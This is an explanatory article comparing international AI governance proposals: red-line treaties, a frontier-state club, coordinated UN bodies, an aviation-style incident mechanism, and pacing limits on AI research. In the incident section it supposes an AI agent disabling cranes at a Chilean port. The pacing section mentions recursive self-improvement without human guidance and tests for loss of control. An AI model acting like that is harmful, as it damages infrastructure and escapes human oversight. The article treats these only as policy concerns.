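Proposals for AI borrow from all four regimes. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei each asked the Security Council for several of them. According to Xinhua, Bengio wanted agreements that promote AI that is safe by design, as well as a shared way to report incidents. Altman asked for:

- common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks
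- fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents
- secure channels for warning governments and infrastructure operators about new vulnerabilities

Amodei's list was:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments
- global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with notification of incidents that affect global security

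All three wanted incident reporting, but in Xinhua's account only Amodei asked for a way to verify commitments. Each of the main proposals under discussion would close only some of the gaps.

| Proposal | Gap it would mainly close | Gap it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty on red lines | Coverage of risks | Verification, unless it has inspectors |
| Club of frontier states | Verification and enforcement among members | Participation |
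| Coordinated existing bodies | Participation | Verification and enforcement |
| Global incident mechanism | Incident reporting, and some gaps in knowledge | Enforcement |
| Limits on the pace of development | Speed | Verification |

### A treaty on red lines

Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons is a red line that no government could easily oppose. But a 1972 convention already prohibits developing biological weapons, and it has no inspectorate. A second ban would add little unless states also agreed on how to verify compliance, and a few scientists with a copied model would be very hard to find.

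A more useful treaty would require each state to make its developers test for this danger and block requests for help with such weapons. Foreign experts could then examine the tests and try the filters themselves. Open-weight models would remain a problem, because users can remove the filters.

Red lines based on computing power are easier to check, but experts disagree widely about where to draw them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four would prohibit training runs above a set limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The lowest limit is a tenth of the computation at which the EU's extra duties begin.

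### A club of frontier states

Amodei's September plan asked democracies to agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress, then seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Britain has proposed something broader. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would commit countries to four aims:

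- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month.

A club can reward its members with chips, models and test results, so expulsion would be a real loss. Most summit declarations carry no comparable penalty.

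The best objection to a club is that its rules would lack legitimacy. Camelli and de Mooij argue that they would reflect the power of a few countries, when more than 150 have no major AI computing hub. This is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because a country left out of the club would not be bound by its rules and could host a model that the members had banned. A club that also left out China would lack one of the two countries that matter most.

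### Existing bodies, better coordinated

Kerry and colleagues prefer to strengthen the existing network of organisations. Camelli and de Mooij want the UN to unite it under a single framework with six annexes, including ones on testing frontier models, access to computing power and making national rules compatible. The last annex would set out three ways to coordinate the bodies involved: a council, an inter-agency mechanism or an observatory. Camelli and de Mooij argue that cooperation on climate change, migration and health advanced only when governments brought scattered initiatives into one agreement.

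This plan would allow the broadest participation, since every UN member could help negotiate it. It would also build on existing work. However, none of the international bodies involved can enter a company's laboratory or stop a release, and coordinating them would not give them those powers. Camelli and de Mooij hoped to prepare the framework over the first two Global Dialogues, but the Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate.

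### A global incident mechanism

Aviation offers a good model for this proposal. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft may take part. Investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days. They aim to prevent another accident rather than to assign blame.

Under similar rules for AI, if an American AI agent disabled the cranes at a Chilean port, Chile would have the right, which it lacks today, to lead the inquiry and have American specialists help it read the developer's logs.

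But governments may withhold the details that matter most, as the United States did with the cryptographic weaknesses. A plane crash is harder to hide than an AI incident, and its details rarely reveal a weapon. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, suggested to the Security Council that companies be required to share full records of what their AI agents did, but such records could also help attackers.

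A mechanism for reporting AI incidents could still start with those that have already caused visible harm, since there is less to gain from keeping them secret. It would also need much less trust than a limit on development, because a state that reports an accident gives up little of its lead.

### Limits on the pace of development

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. The idea has public support too. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast.

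The companies' leaders made more detailed proposals on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators embedded in companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

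Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). A company that trained four frontier models a year would wait a total of 56 days under Anthropic's rule and 360 days under a 90-day rule. Its research would be delayed by less than that, because it could continue working with older models in the meantime.

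OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The pace would then depend on evidence of safety rather than a schedule. But a model can be far better than people at mathematics and worse at noticing that its test environment is real, so the companies would first have to agree on what to measure.

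These proposals would give diplomacy more time, unlike others that try to speed it up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that nobody yet knows what pacing means or how to implement it. The November proposals answer part of that objection because a 14-day wait is easy to understand.

One country can slow down safely only while its lead lasts. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk from AI very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international deal. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly only if negotiations fail. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

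A pause could persuade China to hold back as well if the two countries are in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would give China the chance to take the payoff of 9. A short, announced delay would sacrifice less and might show which game they are in, but only if each country could see how the other responded.

At present, neither the US nor China could tell whether the other's companies had used a new model for research during a 14-day wait, because this can't be seen from outside a company's offices. Embedded evaluators could check this at Anthropic, and Amodei says a White House accord on AI has encouraged other American companies to take similar steps. Each government would still need a reason to believe the evaluators in the other country. IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures before either side needs them, and having national AI institutes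 develop the technical means together. This work would not commit either government to slowing down.
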